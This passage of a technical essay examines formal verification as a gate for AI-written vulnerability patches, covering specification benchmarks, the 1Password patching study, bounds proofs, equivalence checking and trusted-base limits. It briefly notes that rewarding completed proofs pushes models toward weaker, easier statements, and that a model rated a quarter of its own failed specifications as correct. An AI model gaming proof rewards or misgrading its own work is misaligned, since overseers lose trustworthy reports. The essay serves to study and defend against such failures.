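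*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models wrote preconditions and postconditions for 581 Codeforces problems in Verus, a deductive verifier for Rust. It turned each specification into runnable code and checked whether it accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of the test cases came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs.

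Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test on 77.8 percent of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1 percent. Three models with downloadable weights scored between 21.5 and 25.5 percent. All of these models were released by mid-2026, and the leading companies have since released stronger ones. Misunderstanding the problem does not fully explain the errors, because GPT-5.3-Codex wrote correct Python programs for 153 of the 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification.

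Some specifications left out necessary assumptions about the input, some accepted wrong outputs, and some rejected correct ones. A missing assumption only causes false alarms, but a postcondition that accepts wrong outputs can let a faulty program pass.

Testing specifications only on inputs and outputs they should accept made them look better than they were. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all such tests on 76.6 percent of the problems, but on only 57.8 percent once the tests included inputs and outputs that a specification should reject. In a gate, the old code can serve as a test of this second kind, because a good contract has to reject it.

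A model can't simply take over the review either. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge 191 of its own specifications that had failed a test, and it marked 49, about a quarter, as correct.

Models make similar mistakes when they describe whole systems. In an article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, one team describes asking Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a distributed database. The result passed the automatic checks, but it resembled the original paper on Raft, the algorithm Etcd uses, and had little to do with Etcd's own code. *SysMoBench* (Cheng et al., 2026) presents a benchmark of such tasks covering eleven real systems. Tolmach and Klaus report that models scored near 100 percent on syntax but only around 46 percent on agreement with the code.

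*FaithformBench* (2026) studies tools that translate mathematical reasoning into formal statements. Tolmach and Klaus describe one test in which the researchers gave a tool the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The tool declared x to be a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, the false claim became provable. This is the same error as writing contradictory preconditions. In tests on 12,784 reasoning steps, all four tools trained specifically for this task often turned false steps into provable statements, while general-purpose models did this much less often.

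A stricter precondition weakens the statement proved about a function, because the proof then covers fewer calls. Weaker statements are easier to prove, so rewarding a model for completed proofs favours them.

### Reviewing a change to a precondition

People therefore have to approve preconditions, but a verifier can show them how a change affects the contract. *VerusEval* (2026) uses Verus to prove whether a model's contract is stronger than, weaker than or equivalent to a reference contract. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, at least two researchers compared the contracts by hand for each result to make sure that the model hadn't replaced the original task with a trivial one.

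A gate can check a model's proposed precondition against the approved contract by having a solver try to prove that the approved precondition implies the new one. If the proof succeeds, the new precondition still allows every call that the old one allowed. For the line that limits `pkt[0]`, the proof fails, and a solver could return `len = 4` and `pkt[0] = 200` as a counterexample. These values describe the attacker's packet, so the reviewer can see which input the new precondition would exclude.

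A function's first contract has no earlier version to compare it with, but reviewers can write down, next to each precondition, which code makes it true. NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* does something similar for SPARK, with tables that link the verifier's assumptions to the steps in the company's process that satisfy them. For `read_payload`, the entry for `len >= 1` would be the check `got < 1` in `handle_client`, and the entry for `cap` would be the declaration of `out`. The reviewer would find no code to enter for the precondition that limits `pkt[0]`, because nothing in the program checks that byte.

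## Patches that stay in bounds and are still wrong

The sound contract for `read_payload` has a realistic precondition, and WP can't prove the unpatched function against it. But the contract has no postcondition, so the gate accepts any patch that stays in bounds, including some that no maintainer would want.

### Bad patches that pass the proof

The correct patch returns -1 if the message doesn't fit. A code model could write any of these in its place:

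```c
  /* Reject everything */
  return -1;

  /* Reject long messages */
  if (n > len - 1 || n > cap || n > 64) return -1;

  /* Shorten the copy */
  if (n > len - 1) n = len - 1;
  if (n > cap) n = cap;
```

WP proves all three patches. A function that always returns -1 doesn't need the loop, so that patch can delete it, and WP then only has to prove that the read of `pkt[0]` is in bounds. The 64-byte limit adds a condition to the correct check, so `n <= len - 1` and `n <= cap` still hold inside the loop. The two lines that shorten the copy also ensure that `n` is at most `len - 1` and at most `cap`, and `n` can't be negative because the precondition requires `len >= 1` and `cap >= 0`.

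Users would notice at once if the function rejected everything. The 64-byte limit could go unnoticed for months if most messages are short. Shortening the message is even harder to notice, because the function reports success. The 4-byte packet that starts with 200 now produces a 3-byte message and the result 3, which the caller can't distinguish from the result of a packet with a correct length byte. The function also shortens valid messages when the destination is too small, so the user name "administrator" becomes "admin" if there is room for only five bytes.

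A patch can even leak data while keeping every access in bounds. Suppose a model wraps the loop in the right condition but still ends the function with `return n`. For the same attack packet, the function copies nothing and returns 200. Its caller `handle_client` then sends the client 200 bytes of `out`, an uninitialised 256-byte array, so the reply contains whatever earlier function calls left there. WP would report this only if the contract of `reply` required initialised data.

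The proofs miss these errors because their obligations cover addresses, numeric overflow and the end of the loop, but not the returned value or the bytes in `out`. Proofs also missed functional errors in Philipp's SPARK programs, where an agent swapped two inputs in a key formula.

Callers may need the weak postcondition `ensures -1 <= \result <= cap`, but all three patches satisfy it. They also satisfy the earlier line requiring each copied byte to come from the right position. Adding `ensures \result == -1 || \result == pkt[0]` excludes the shortened copy, but a function that always returns -1 still passes, so the contract also has to specify when the function must succeed.

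### The dispute over 1Password's figures

In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password counted how often models write patches like these. They had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six vulnerabilities disclosed between March and May 2026 in the Linux kernel, Chrome, Exim, ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. They chose flaws whose official fixes touched several files, functions or code paths. Each model wrote 540 patches per vulnerability under varying instructions, some of which were deliberately wrong. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix, which left 6,080.

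Of these patches, 26.0 percent fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else. Another 20.1 percent fixed it but altered unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9 percent left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both. 1Password had expected a success rate above 67 percent. Correct guidance about the vulnerability and its fix raised the share of patches that fixed it and changed nothing else to 31 percent, and wrong guidance lowered it to 15 percent.

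The grading is a weak point of the study. The two models graded their own patches and each other's, using the official fix as a guide. According to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that draws on the paper's later pages, these grades matched human review only 65.9 percent of the time. The official fix for the Linux flaw also contained an off-by-one error, which the maintainers corrected one commit later. The models repeated that error in 248 patches and the graders caught it in 24, so some patches that count as clean fixes were faulty.

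The security company Trail of Bits objected for the opposite reason, that the study made the models look worse than they are. In its September 2026 reply, summarised by Wheeler in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, the company said that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that the models ran at their default reasoning settings instead of the highest. It recounted the results and found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86 percent) blocked the exploit supplied with the task.

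Both sides have interests here. 1Password used the paper to launch a research unit. Hussain (2026) notes in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a patching programme that the paper criticises. Hussain, who once worked at Trail of Bits, also faults the paper for claiming there was very little prior work.

The two results are compatible, because a patch can block one exploit and leave another route to the same flaw open, and the recount didn't test for changed behaviour. Trail of Bits itself calls the 86 percent far too generous as a measure of repair. A function that always returns -1 would count as a success in the recount, since it blocks every attack. The share of correct repairs is therefore below 86 percent, but the study's own grades are too unreliable to show how far below. In an October update, 1Password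 conceded that its constraints may have limited the models.

### Patches that stop a crash and leave its cause

Two other studies grade patches by running the patched programs instead of asking a model. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) uses 112 old bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. Each bug comes with an input that triggers it and the tests the maintainers added with their own fix. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 90.2 percent of cases but passed the maintainers' tests in only 60.7 percent. A third of the patches that stopped the crash failed those tests. The projects' older tests caught few of the faulty patches, because 94.6 percent of the patches passed them.

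One example is a bug in PHP's `range()` function, which builds a list of values between two limits. The call `range(9.9, [])` made PHP treat an empty array as text and crash. PHP's developers corrected the faulty condition. A more defensive patch instead throws an error whenever either limit isn't text at that point in the code. It stops the crash and passes the old tests, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept by converting the text to a number.

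Failing a maintainer's test doesn't always make a patch wrong, since the test may require one of several reasonable behaviours. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a broader check on 213 C and C++ tasks. For each task they wrote a reference fix and used fuzzing to generate more inputs, some that crash the faulty program and some that are harmless. A patch had to stop every crash, produce the same output as the reference fix on the harmless inputs, and pass the project's tests. The best of eleven agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2 percent of the tasks but met all three conditions in 59.2 percent. Raising its budget from $5 to $25 per task added only about two percentage points.

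The tasks are harder than average because Shen and colleagues chose bugs whose fix lies outside the functions on the crash stack, the list of functions that were running when the program crashed. A model therefore can't find where to make the fix just by reading the crash report. One example comes from mruby, a small Ruby interpreter. Its compiler should pack a call's arguments into an array once there are 15 of them, but because of a wrong constant it sometimes didn't. The code that ran the call then treated an ordinary value as a pointer to an array and read out of bounds.

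The agent's patch checks, at the point of the crash, whether the first value is an array. That protects one operation on strings, but a similar operation on arrays still reads out of bounds. And if the first argument is an array, the check passes and the program uses it as the whole argument list, so it computes with the wrong data without crashing.

Models are getting better at writing correct patches. On 63 vulnerabilities from a US government contest, an agent from 2025 wrote 33 correct patches and the best agent in early 2026 wrote about 45, according to Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026).

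### Which of these failures a bounds proof would catch

A bounds proof covers every input and every access in the verified code, so it doesn't matter which input the model was given.

| What the patch does | Example | Result of a bounds proof |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks one route to an overrun and misses another | mruby: the operation on arrays still overruns | Fails, if the gate covers that code |
| Stops the overrun but produces wrong output | assimp, which reads 3D models: the patch changes the number of faces | Succeeds |
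| Deletes the feature | nDPI, which analyses network traffic: the patch removes the code that reads details of encrypted connections | Succeeds |
| Rejects valid input | PHP: `range(9.9, '0')` | Succeeds |
| Leaves a flaw that involves no overrun | Spring AI: user input can still run as code | Succeeds or doesn't apply |

The PatchBench results give a rough estimate of how many faulty patches would pass such a gate. Codex stopped the original crash in 207 tasks, but in 33 of them a related input still caused a memory error. A gate that caught all such errors would have rejected those 33 patches. Of the remaining 174, up to 48 (28%) had some other defect, usually changed output or a failed test. A gate that checked only for out-of-bounds accesses would reject somewhat fewer faulty patches, because PatchBench also includes other memory errors.

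A proof can also make a flawed patch worth merging. Le and colleagues call a patch that stops the crash but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. With a proof, the assurance about the overrun is justified. If attackers are already exploiting `read_payload`, a maintainer could sensibly merge the 64-byte limit today and replace it next week, provided someone knows about the limit, which the contract has to reveal.

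### A full postcondition

For a function as small as `read_payload`, people can specify the result completely. ACSL lets them divide a contract into behaviours, each with its own `assumes` line for the calls it applies to:

```c
    behavior fits:
      assumes pkt[0] <= len - 1 && pkt[0] <= cap;
      ensures \result == pkt[0];
      ensures \forall integer k; 0 <= k < pkt[0] ==> out[k] == pkt[k+1];
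    behavior too_long:
      assumes pkt[0] > len - 1 || pkt[0] > cap;
      assigns \nothing;
      ensures \result == -1;
    complete behaviors;
    disjoint behaviors;
```

If the message fits, the function must copy all of it and return its length. If it doesn't fit, the function must return -1 and leave `out` unchanged. The last two lines make WP prove that exactly one behaviour applies to each call. The correct patch needs one more loop invariant, stating that the first `i` bytes are in place.

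This contract rejects all the bad patches. The patch that always returns -1 fails on a 4-byte packet that starts with 3, because the result should be 3. The patch with the 64-byte limit fails on a 65-byte message that fits. The patch that shortens the copy and the patch that leaks `out` both fail in the behaviour `too_long`, where the result should be -1.

The addition is ten lines long, twice the length of the patched function's body. It restates the program in another notation, so a reviewer has about as much to read as before, though the contract can be reused for later patches. For an image decoder, a full postcondition would have to describe the whole image format. Someone also had to choose -1 as the result for a malformed packet, a decision the bounds contract didn't require.

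### The old code as a specification

Most of what a patched function should do, the old function already did. A gate can use that, and require the patch to change nothing on inputs the old code handled safely:

```
for all x:  if Old is safe on x, then New(x) = Old(x)
```

For `read_payload`, x includes the packet, the two lengths and the initial contents of `out`. The old code is safe exactly when `pkt[0] <= len - 1 && pkt[0] <= cap`. This condition hid the bug when it was used as a `requires` line, but here it only selects the inputs for the comparison.

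The formula rejects both the function that always returns -1 and the 64-byte limit, and nobody had to write a postcondition. For the packet that starts with 3, the old code returned 3, but the first function returns -1. For `pkt[0] = 65`, `len = 66` and `cap = 65`, the old code returned 65, but the version with the limit returns -1.

But the formula accepts the shortened copy. If the message fits, neither of that patch's two conditions is true, so the patch behaves exactly like the old code. If the message doesn't fit, the old code read or wrote out of bounds. C defines no result for that, so there is no `Old(x)` for the patch to match.

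How a program should handle a malformed packet is a design decision. The standard for the TLS feature behind Heartbleed requires programs to discard a message whose stated length is too large. C's `snprintf` shortens text that doesn't fit but returns the full length so that the caller can detect the truncation. A logging tool might reasonably keep whatever arrived. Analyzing the old `read_payload` can't show which of these behaviors its maintainers want. PatchBench mainly requires that inputs that crashed the old program no longer cause a memory error, so it would accept the shortened copy unless one of the project's tests covered the case.

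The unpatched function also satisfies the formula, because it is compared with itself. So does the off-by-one patch, because it differs from the correct patch only on inputs where the old code was unsafe. The gate therefore needs the bounds proof as well.

WP isn't well suited to this comparison, because it sees other functions only through their contracts. A bounded model checker follows calls into the code, so it can compare two versions directly:

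```c
void compare(void) {
  int len = nondet_int(), cap = nondet_int();
  assume(1 <= len && len <= 256 && 0 <= cap && cap <= 256);
  unsigned char *pkt = malloc(len);
  unsigned char *a = malloc(cap), *b = malloc(cap);
  assume(pkt != NULL && a != NULL && b != NULL);
  assume(pkt[0] <= len - 1 && pkt[0] <= cap);
  int r_old = read_payload_old(pkt, len, a, cap);
  int r_new = read_payload_new(pkt, len, b, cap);
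  assert(r_old == r_new);
  for (int i = 0; i < r_old; i++)
    assert(a[i] == b[i]);
}
```

The limit of 256 leaves room for the longest possible message, but a patch that rejected every packet over 1,000 bytes would still pass the check. Whoever writes such a comparison also has to decide what counts as output. Here the final loop compares only the copied bytes, so the check would miss a patch that overwrote the rest of the destination.

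A comparison can also be too strict. AutoPatchBench, a benchmark from Meta (2025), compares the internal state of functions in the patched program with that in a reference version. Shen and colleagues object that this can reject good patches, because two programs can produce the same output through different internal states. PatchBench therefore compares only the programs' final output.

A correct patch sometimes has to break the formula. In mruby, the faulty compiler made some programs compute wrong results without any memory error. The developers' fix corrects those results, so it disagrees with the old code on inputs where the old code was safe. When the comparison fails, the gate should therefore show a maintainer the input and both results and let the maintainer choose, which takes a few seconds for `pkt[0] = 65`.

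### Differential assertion checking and related methods

Researchers used verifiers to compare program versions well before code models existed. In differential assertion checking, which Shuvendu Lahiri, Kenneth McMillan and colleagues described in 2013, the tool looks for an input on which the old version passes all its assertions and the new version fails one. With the bounds assertions from the RTE plug-in, it would look for an input on which the patch introduces an overrun.

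The method combines the old and new versions into one program and gives it to an ordinary verifier, which assumes that the old version's assertions held and tries to prove the new version's. Each loop needs an invariant that links the two versions, such as `i_old == i_new`. This is often easier to find than an invariant describing what the loop computes, because most patches don't change most loops.

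All the bad patches for `read_payload` pass this check, since none of them adds an overrun. The off-by-one patch also passes, because it is never less safe than the original. Unlike agreement on safe inputs, this check compares the two versions' failures rather than their results. But it can work without a contract. If nobody has written that `pkt` is readable, WP can't prove the read of `pkt[0]` safe, but differential assertion checking raises no alarm, because the old version makes the same read. A project could therefore use it on the large part of its code that has no contracts, to catch patches that make the code less safe.

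Regression verification, which Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman developed for C in the late 2000s, tries to prove that two versions of a program produce the same outputs. It checks one function at a time. Once it has proved that the two versions of a function agree, it replaces both with the same unknown function wherever other code calls them, so it never has to analyse them again. A refactoring should pass this test on every input, but a security fix is supposed to behave differently on the attacker's input, so the comparison has to leave that input out.

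SPIDER and VeriBin, two tools for recognising patches that are safe to apply, define a safe patch by such conditions. Shen and colleagues based PatchBench's checks on these tools but found their conditions too strict for valid repairs. The mruby fix, for example, makes the program accept more inputs than before. PatchBench therefore compares patches with a reference fix. A maintainer waiting for a patch has no reference fix and must compare the patch with the old code instead, which Shen and colleagues describe as the weaker standard.

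### Testing a contract with mutations

Mutation testing, a method from the 1970s for grading test suites, can show people who write a postcondition what it still allows. A tool makes a small change to a correct program and runs the tests. If the tests still pass, they don't check whatever the change affected. For a contract, the tool runs the verifier instead of the tests. DeepMind's researchers did something similar by hand when they put two old bugs back into Signal's code.

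Each row of the table shows the correctly patched `read_payload` with one change. In the middle column, the gate requires a bounds proof and the same behavior as the old code on every input the old code handled safely.

| Change to the correct function | Bounds proof | Bounds and agreement | Full postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| `n > len - 1` becomes `n > len` | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
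| The check `n > cap` disappears | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| `n > len - 1` becomes `n >= len - 1` | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| `pkt[i + 1]` becomes `pkt[i]` | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| `return n` becomes `return 0` | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| `return -1` becomes `return n` | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| `n > len - 1` becomes `n >= len` | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

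The bounds proof rejects two of the six harmful changes, and adding agreement raises that to five. The sixth, which returns `n` for a message that doesn't fit, causes the leak from `handle_client`. The change in the last row is harmless because the two conditions are equivalent for whole numbers, so every sound specification has to accept it. Someone has to separate harmless changes that pass from real gaps in the specification, though a solver can often prove that two conditions are equivalent.

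Each surviving change gives reviewers a concrete question, such as whether the function may return 0 after copying a message. They will know the answer, even though they may not notice that the contract lacks a line about the return value. A model can generate the changes and group the survivors, and checking each change takes one verifier run on a single function.

A rejection is weaker evidence, because the changed loop may just need a different invariant. So the gate should check which proof obligation failed, as it does when it tests a contract on the old code.

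Small changes also don't cover everything that models do. For example, no single small edit turns the correct patch into the shortened copy. Projects that use a gate will collect better examples, because every patch that a person rejects after a successful proof shows a gap in the contract. Adding the patch to the set of mutations ensures that the next version of the contract excludes it.

### Security flaws without an overrun

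Many vulnerabilities involve no memory error. Suppose the same server lets users delete their files:

```c
int delete_file(int user, struct file *files, int count, int id)
{
  if (id < 0 || id >= count) return -1;
  files[id].deleted = 1;
  return 0;
}
```

If `files` has `count` elements, WP can prove that the function stays within the array's bounds. But the function doesn't check who owns a file before deleting it, so any user can delete anyone else's files. Programmers call this a logic bug because the mistake is in what the code was written to do.

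Requiring agreement with the old code makes this problem worse, because it would reject the patch that adds the missing permission check. The old function is memory-safe on every input, so the formula requires the new one to behave identically on every input. A gate should therefore apply the formula only to patches for memory errors, or have a person approve the inputs on which behaviour may change.

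Mutation testing doesn't reveal the gap either. Deleting a check can show that a contract ignores it, but this function has no permission check to delete.

At least three of the six vulnerabilities in the 1Password study were outside the scope of a bounds proof. ActiveMQ and Spring AI are mostly written in Java and Gemini CLI in TypeScript, languages that check array accesses at run time. In Spring AI, user text reached an evaluator that could run it as code. Both models often fixed this by neutralizing selected characters, which blocks the known attack but may miss variants. The robust fix is to use an evaluator that can't run dangerous expressions. According to 1Password, more than a third of the patches graded as complete fixes were fragile in this way. Le and colleagues' collection includes a Go library that removes dangerous code from web pages and compared HTML tag names incorrectly.

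A verifier can handle a permission rule once someone has written it down:

```c
    behavior not_owner:
      assumes 0 <= id < count && files[id].owner != user;
      assigns \nothing;
      ensures \result == -1;
```

With this addition, WP can no longer prove the faulty function but can prove one that compares the owner with the user before changing anything. The rule still depends on `user` being the person who sent the request. If the server takes that number from the packet without checking a password, an attacker can enter someone else's, and the proof of `delete_file` remains valid. To rule that out, the contract has to tie `user` to a successful login, much as `read_payload` needed a ghost variable to tie `len` to the number of bytes received.

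## What lies outside the proof: other memory errors, libraries, compilers and the verifier

A buffer-safety proof shows that every index stays inside its array. A program with such a proof can still misuse memory, because the array may no longer exist, may hold old data, or may change while the function reads it. The proof also covers only the C source code, while the computer runs machine code that depends on libraries, an operating system and a processor that the verifier never examined. In verification, the trusted base is everything that the proof doesn't check but that must be correct for the proof to apply to the running program.

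### Memory that the program has already freed

A C program gets memory from `malloc` and gives it back with `free`. A use after free is an access through a pointer to memory that the program has given back. In this example, `release` is a project's own wrapper around `free`:

```c
  unsigned char *pkt = receive_new(&len);
  release(pkt);
  int n = read_payload(pkt, len, out, 256);
```

The patched `read_payload` stays within the `len` bytes. But if those bytes have already been freed, `malloc` may have given them to another part of the program that stored a password there, and `read_payload` would copy the password into `out`.

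ACSL's `\valid` holds only for memory that is currently allocated, so the precondition is false at this call, but WP may still prove it. Frama-C's current manual for WP lists the ACSL clauses for allocation and deallocation as not yet implemented, so no contract for `release` can make WP treat the block as freed. If the contract states only that `release` changes no variables, WP still treats `pkt` as valid after the call.

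Ferreol, Bernier and colleagues (2024), in *Selected case studies*, ran into this limit when WP couldn't process the standard contract of `malloc`. They describe earlier work that avoided the problem by replacing the heap, where `malloc` allocates memory, with one global array. That array exists for the whole run, so a use after free counts as a valid access in such a proof.

Eva, the Frama-C plug-in that tracks possible values through a whole program, does better here. Frama-C's user manual lists use after free and double free among the weaknesses the platform handles, but not memory that a program never frees. A project can run Eva alongside WP, though Eva will raise some false alarms.

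SPARK's ownership rules prevent the error. Each allocated object has one pointer that owns it. Assigning that pointer to another variable moves the ownership, and the program can't use the first variable until it gets a new value. Freeing the object sets the pointer to null. GNATprove checks that the program never reads through a null pointer and also reports memory leaks.

### Uninitialised memory and data races

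Reading an uninitialised array can leak old data even though every access is in bounds, as happened with the patch that returned 200 without copying anything. The RTE plug-in can generate assertions that a value is initialised, but doesn't by default, so `-wp-rte` alone doesn't cover these reads. Eva warns about them, and GNATprove checks initialisation from the bronze level up.

Threads cause a different problem. WP analyses a program as if nothing else were running, so it assumes that a value stays the same until the code under analysis changes it. Suppose a code model writes the length check like this:

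```c
  if (pkt[0] > len - 1 || pkt[0] > cap) return -1;
  int n = pkt[0];
```

WP proves the loop that follows, because no statement between the check and the second line changes `pkt[0]`. But if another thread or process can write to the packet, an attacker can send 4 bytes that start with 3, wait for the check to pass, and change the 3 to 200. The function then reads 197 bytes too many.

The original order, which copies `pkt[0]` into `n` first, is safer but not completely safe. A C compiler may assume that no other thread changes ordinary memory, so it may read `pkt[0]` again instead of keeping `n`. In 2015 Xen's developers fixed flaws that compilers could introduce in this way in Xen, which runs several operating systems on one computer. Declaring the packet `volatile` makes the compiler perform exactly the reads in the source code. It would also make WP reject the version that reads the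 byte twice, because WP by default treats every `volatile` read as a new unknown value.

Frama-C has a separate analysis for threads called Mthread, which builds on Eva and can include interrupt handlers. It has been in the open-source release since version 31, according to Frama-C's *Latest News*, but the developers still call it experimental. The user manual also warns that Frama-C ignores `_Atomic`, the C keyword for variables that threads can share safely, and that it does not handle races with signal handlers.

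SPARK allows threads, which Ada calls tasks, but they may share a variable only if it is synchronised, for example inside a protected object that admits one writer at a time. GNATprove reports any other shared access as a possible data race. It does not analyse C code, so its guarantee does not cover a C thread that writes to a SPARK array.

### Running out of memory

`malloc` returns a null pointer when it can't provide the memory. If the contract for `malloc` allows for that, the bounds assertions fail wherever the program uses the result without checking it. A program that checks every result can still stop working because an attacker made it request too much memory. Frama-C's user manual states that finding excessive allocations would require annotations about memory limits.

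The stack is harder to protect, because C has no way to report that it is full. If a parser calls itself for each opening bracket and uses 128 bytes of stack each time, a file with 65,536 opening brackets exhausts the usual 8 MB stack on Linux. WP can prove that the recursion ends and that every array access is in bounds without checking how deep the recursion goes.

A program that runs out of stack usually crashes, because the operating system keeps an inaccessible gap next to the stack. But a function with a large local array can jump over the gap and write into other memory. The security company Qualys showed in 2017 that attackers could exploit this on several operating systems. The verifier treats each local array as a separate block that is always available, so such a write can happen in code with a complete bounds proof. Compilers have an option that makes functions with large local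 arrays touch the gap first, so the program crashes instead of writing into other memory. Separate tools can calculate how much stack a program needs, but neither WP nor GNATprove does this.

| Error | WP with `-wp-rte` | Other Frama-C plug-ins | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use after free | Can miss it for heap memory | Eva warns | Ownership rules prevent it |
| Uninitialised read | No check by default | Eva warns | Checked from bronze up |
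| Data race | Assumes a single thread | Mthread, experimental | Shared data must be synchronised |
| Full stack | No check | No check | No check |
| Failed allocation | Requires a null check | Eva can require one | No check |

The first three rows matter most for a gate. A patch to fix an overrun often moves a `free` or introduces a new buffer, and a gate that runs only WP wouldn't detect it if the patch replaced an out-of-bounds read with a use after free. Running the project's tests with a sanitizer catches many such mistakes with little effort.

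### The compiler

A proof depends on facts about the target computer, such as how many bits an `int` has. Frama-C takes these from a machine description that the user selects. Suppose a program allocates `count * 4` bytes for `count` integers, and `count` is 1,073,741,825. The product is 4,294,967,300, which fits on a 64-bit system. But it is 4 more than 2^32, so on a 32-bit system the program gets only 4 bytes. A proof made with the 64-bit description does not cover the 32-bit build, so a project that releases both has to run the gate twice.

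Compilers also have bugs. Csmith, which Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr presented in 2011, generates random C programs without undefined behaviour and compiles each with several compilers. If the compiled versions print different results, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without a warning.

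One of the C compilers tested was CompCert, whose optimisations come with a machine-checked proof that they preserve the program's meaning. Csmith found errors in its front end, which had no proof at the time. After the developers fixed them, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no more cases of wrong code. CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith found no errors in the optimisations.

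Testers found that CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of offsets. To reserve stack space, CompCert generated an instruction with the offset -44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for that number, which can't go below -32,768. The proof was valid for a processor without this limit. In this case the assembler, the program that turns instructions into bytes, rejected the code.

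Few projects compile with CompCert. Even the team behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of its C code, uses GCC. Colias Group's *binary verification* (2025) gives the reasons: CompCert produces slower code, and its proofs don't combine with seL4's because they use a different logic and a different definition of C. The team uses translation validation instead. After each compilation, its tools translate the C code and the machine code into a common form, and solvers try to prove that the two agree. This removes the need to trust GCC, but the tools have to repeat the comparison for every new build because they prove nothing about GCC in general.

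A source-level proof does help with one compiler problem, the deletion of checks that could matter only after undefined behaviour. For example, a programmer might test for overflow with `if (x + 1 < x)`, and a compiler may remove the test because signed overflow is undefined. The RTE plug-in generates an assertion that `x + 1` doesn't overflow, so the proof fails and the programmer has to write a test the compiler will keep.

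### The runtime: lean-zip

Programs also depend on a runtime, the library code that allocates memory, reads files and does other basic work. An experiment from April 2026 shows how a runtime can fail even when the code running on it has been verified. Ten AI agents had used the proof language Lean to write lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, along with proofs about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original.

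kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI model Claude wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. The author also removed lean-zip's link to the original C library, which left only the Lean code. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers against six parts of the program, including the ZIP reader and the decompressor, for about 19 hours. It used several sanitizers and also wrote 48 attack files modelled on known zlib flaws.

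The fuzzers made 105,823,818 runs and found four inputs that crashed the program. None of the runs revealed a memory error in lean-zip's own code. But Claude did find a heap overflow in Lean's runtime, which is written in C and C++. To create an array of `n` bytes, the runtime requests memory for the bytes and for a 24-byte header:

```
requested size = 24 + n
```

The sum is a 64-bit number, so it wraps around to 0 at 2^64. For the largest possible `n`, the result is:

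```
n      = 2^64 - 1
24 + n = 2^64 + 23, which wraps around to 23
```

The runtime therefore requests 23 bytes, one fewer than the header alone needs. It then passes 2^64 - 1 to the file-reading function as the array's size in bytes, and the function writes the file's contents past the end of the block.

A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger the error, because an attacker can set every bit of the format's compressed-size field to 1. The flaw affected every version of Lean 4 up to that month, and a five-line program unrelated to lean-zip could also trigger it. A fix was pending when the post appeared.

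The second bug was in lean-zip itself. Its archive reader takes the compressed size from a field in the file and requests that much memory without comparing it with the size of the file, as the common tool `unzip` does. If the field is set to several exabytes, the program runs out of memory and stops. The proofs covered compression and decompression, but there were no theorems about the archive reader.

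The same unchecked field leads to both bugs. If someone had specified and proved that the archive reader never requests more bytes than the file contains, this file could not have reached the faulty line in the runtime. Proofs about a program can therefore protect it from some errors in its trusted base by keeping unusual values from reaching the faulty code.

The round-trip theorem applies only to data that lean-zip compressed itself, but an attacker can send any data. The absence of memory errors in the verified code is probably due in large part to the Lean language, which requires either a proof or a run-time check for ordinary array accesses. C requires neither, so a C version with the same round-trip theorem could still have overruns on malformed files.

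WP would detect the faulty sum in a C program only under some settings. By default, it computes unsigned sums as the processor does, so 24 + (2^64 - 1) is 23 and a write after the header is out of bounds. WP also offers a "natural" model, which treats all integers as unlimited to make proofs easier. The sum is then 2^64 + 23, so the block appears large enough and the write appears safe. WP prints a warning if this model might leave checks out. The gate therefore has to specify the arithmetic model as well as the memory model, and treat the warning as a failure.

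### Where verified systems have failed

The lean-zip bugs fit a pattern that Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington found in 2017. They examined three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several computers. By reading the code and testing it, they found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols.

Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the file system. In Verdi, for example, a client could hide extra commands in a request because the code that packed and unpacked messages didn't separate them properly. Three bugs were in the specifications. The other two were in the verification tools, one of which could report that a program had passed if the prover crashed.

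The last kind of bug is easy to reproduce in a home-made gate. A script that merges a patch whenever the verifier's output doesn't contain the word "failed" will also merge it if the verifier crashes before the first proof. The gate should compare the list of proved obligations with the list of expected ones.

Fonseca's team also built a tool to test the connections between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. So once most of a program has a proof, maintainers can direct their fuzzing at the small part that doesn't. For `read_payload`, that part is `receive` and the code that sends the reply.

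### The operating system and the processor

A C program relies on the operating system to write only where the program asked. If a bug in the operating system's network code copied 80 bytes into the 64-byte array that `handle_client` provides, the overrun would occur outside the code WP analysed. Other programs can interfere too. For example, a debugger can change a variable between the length check and the loop.

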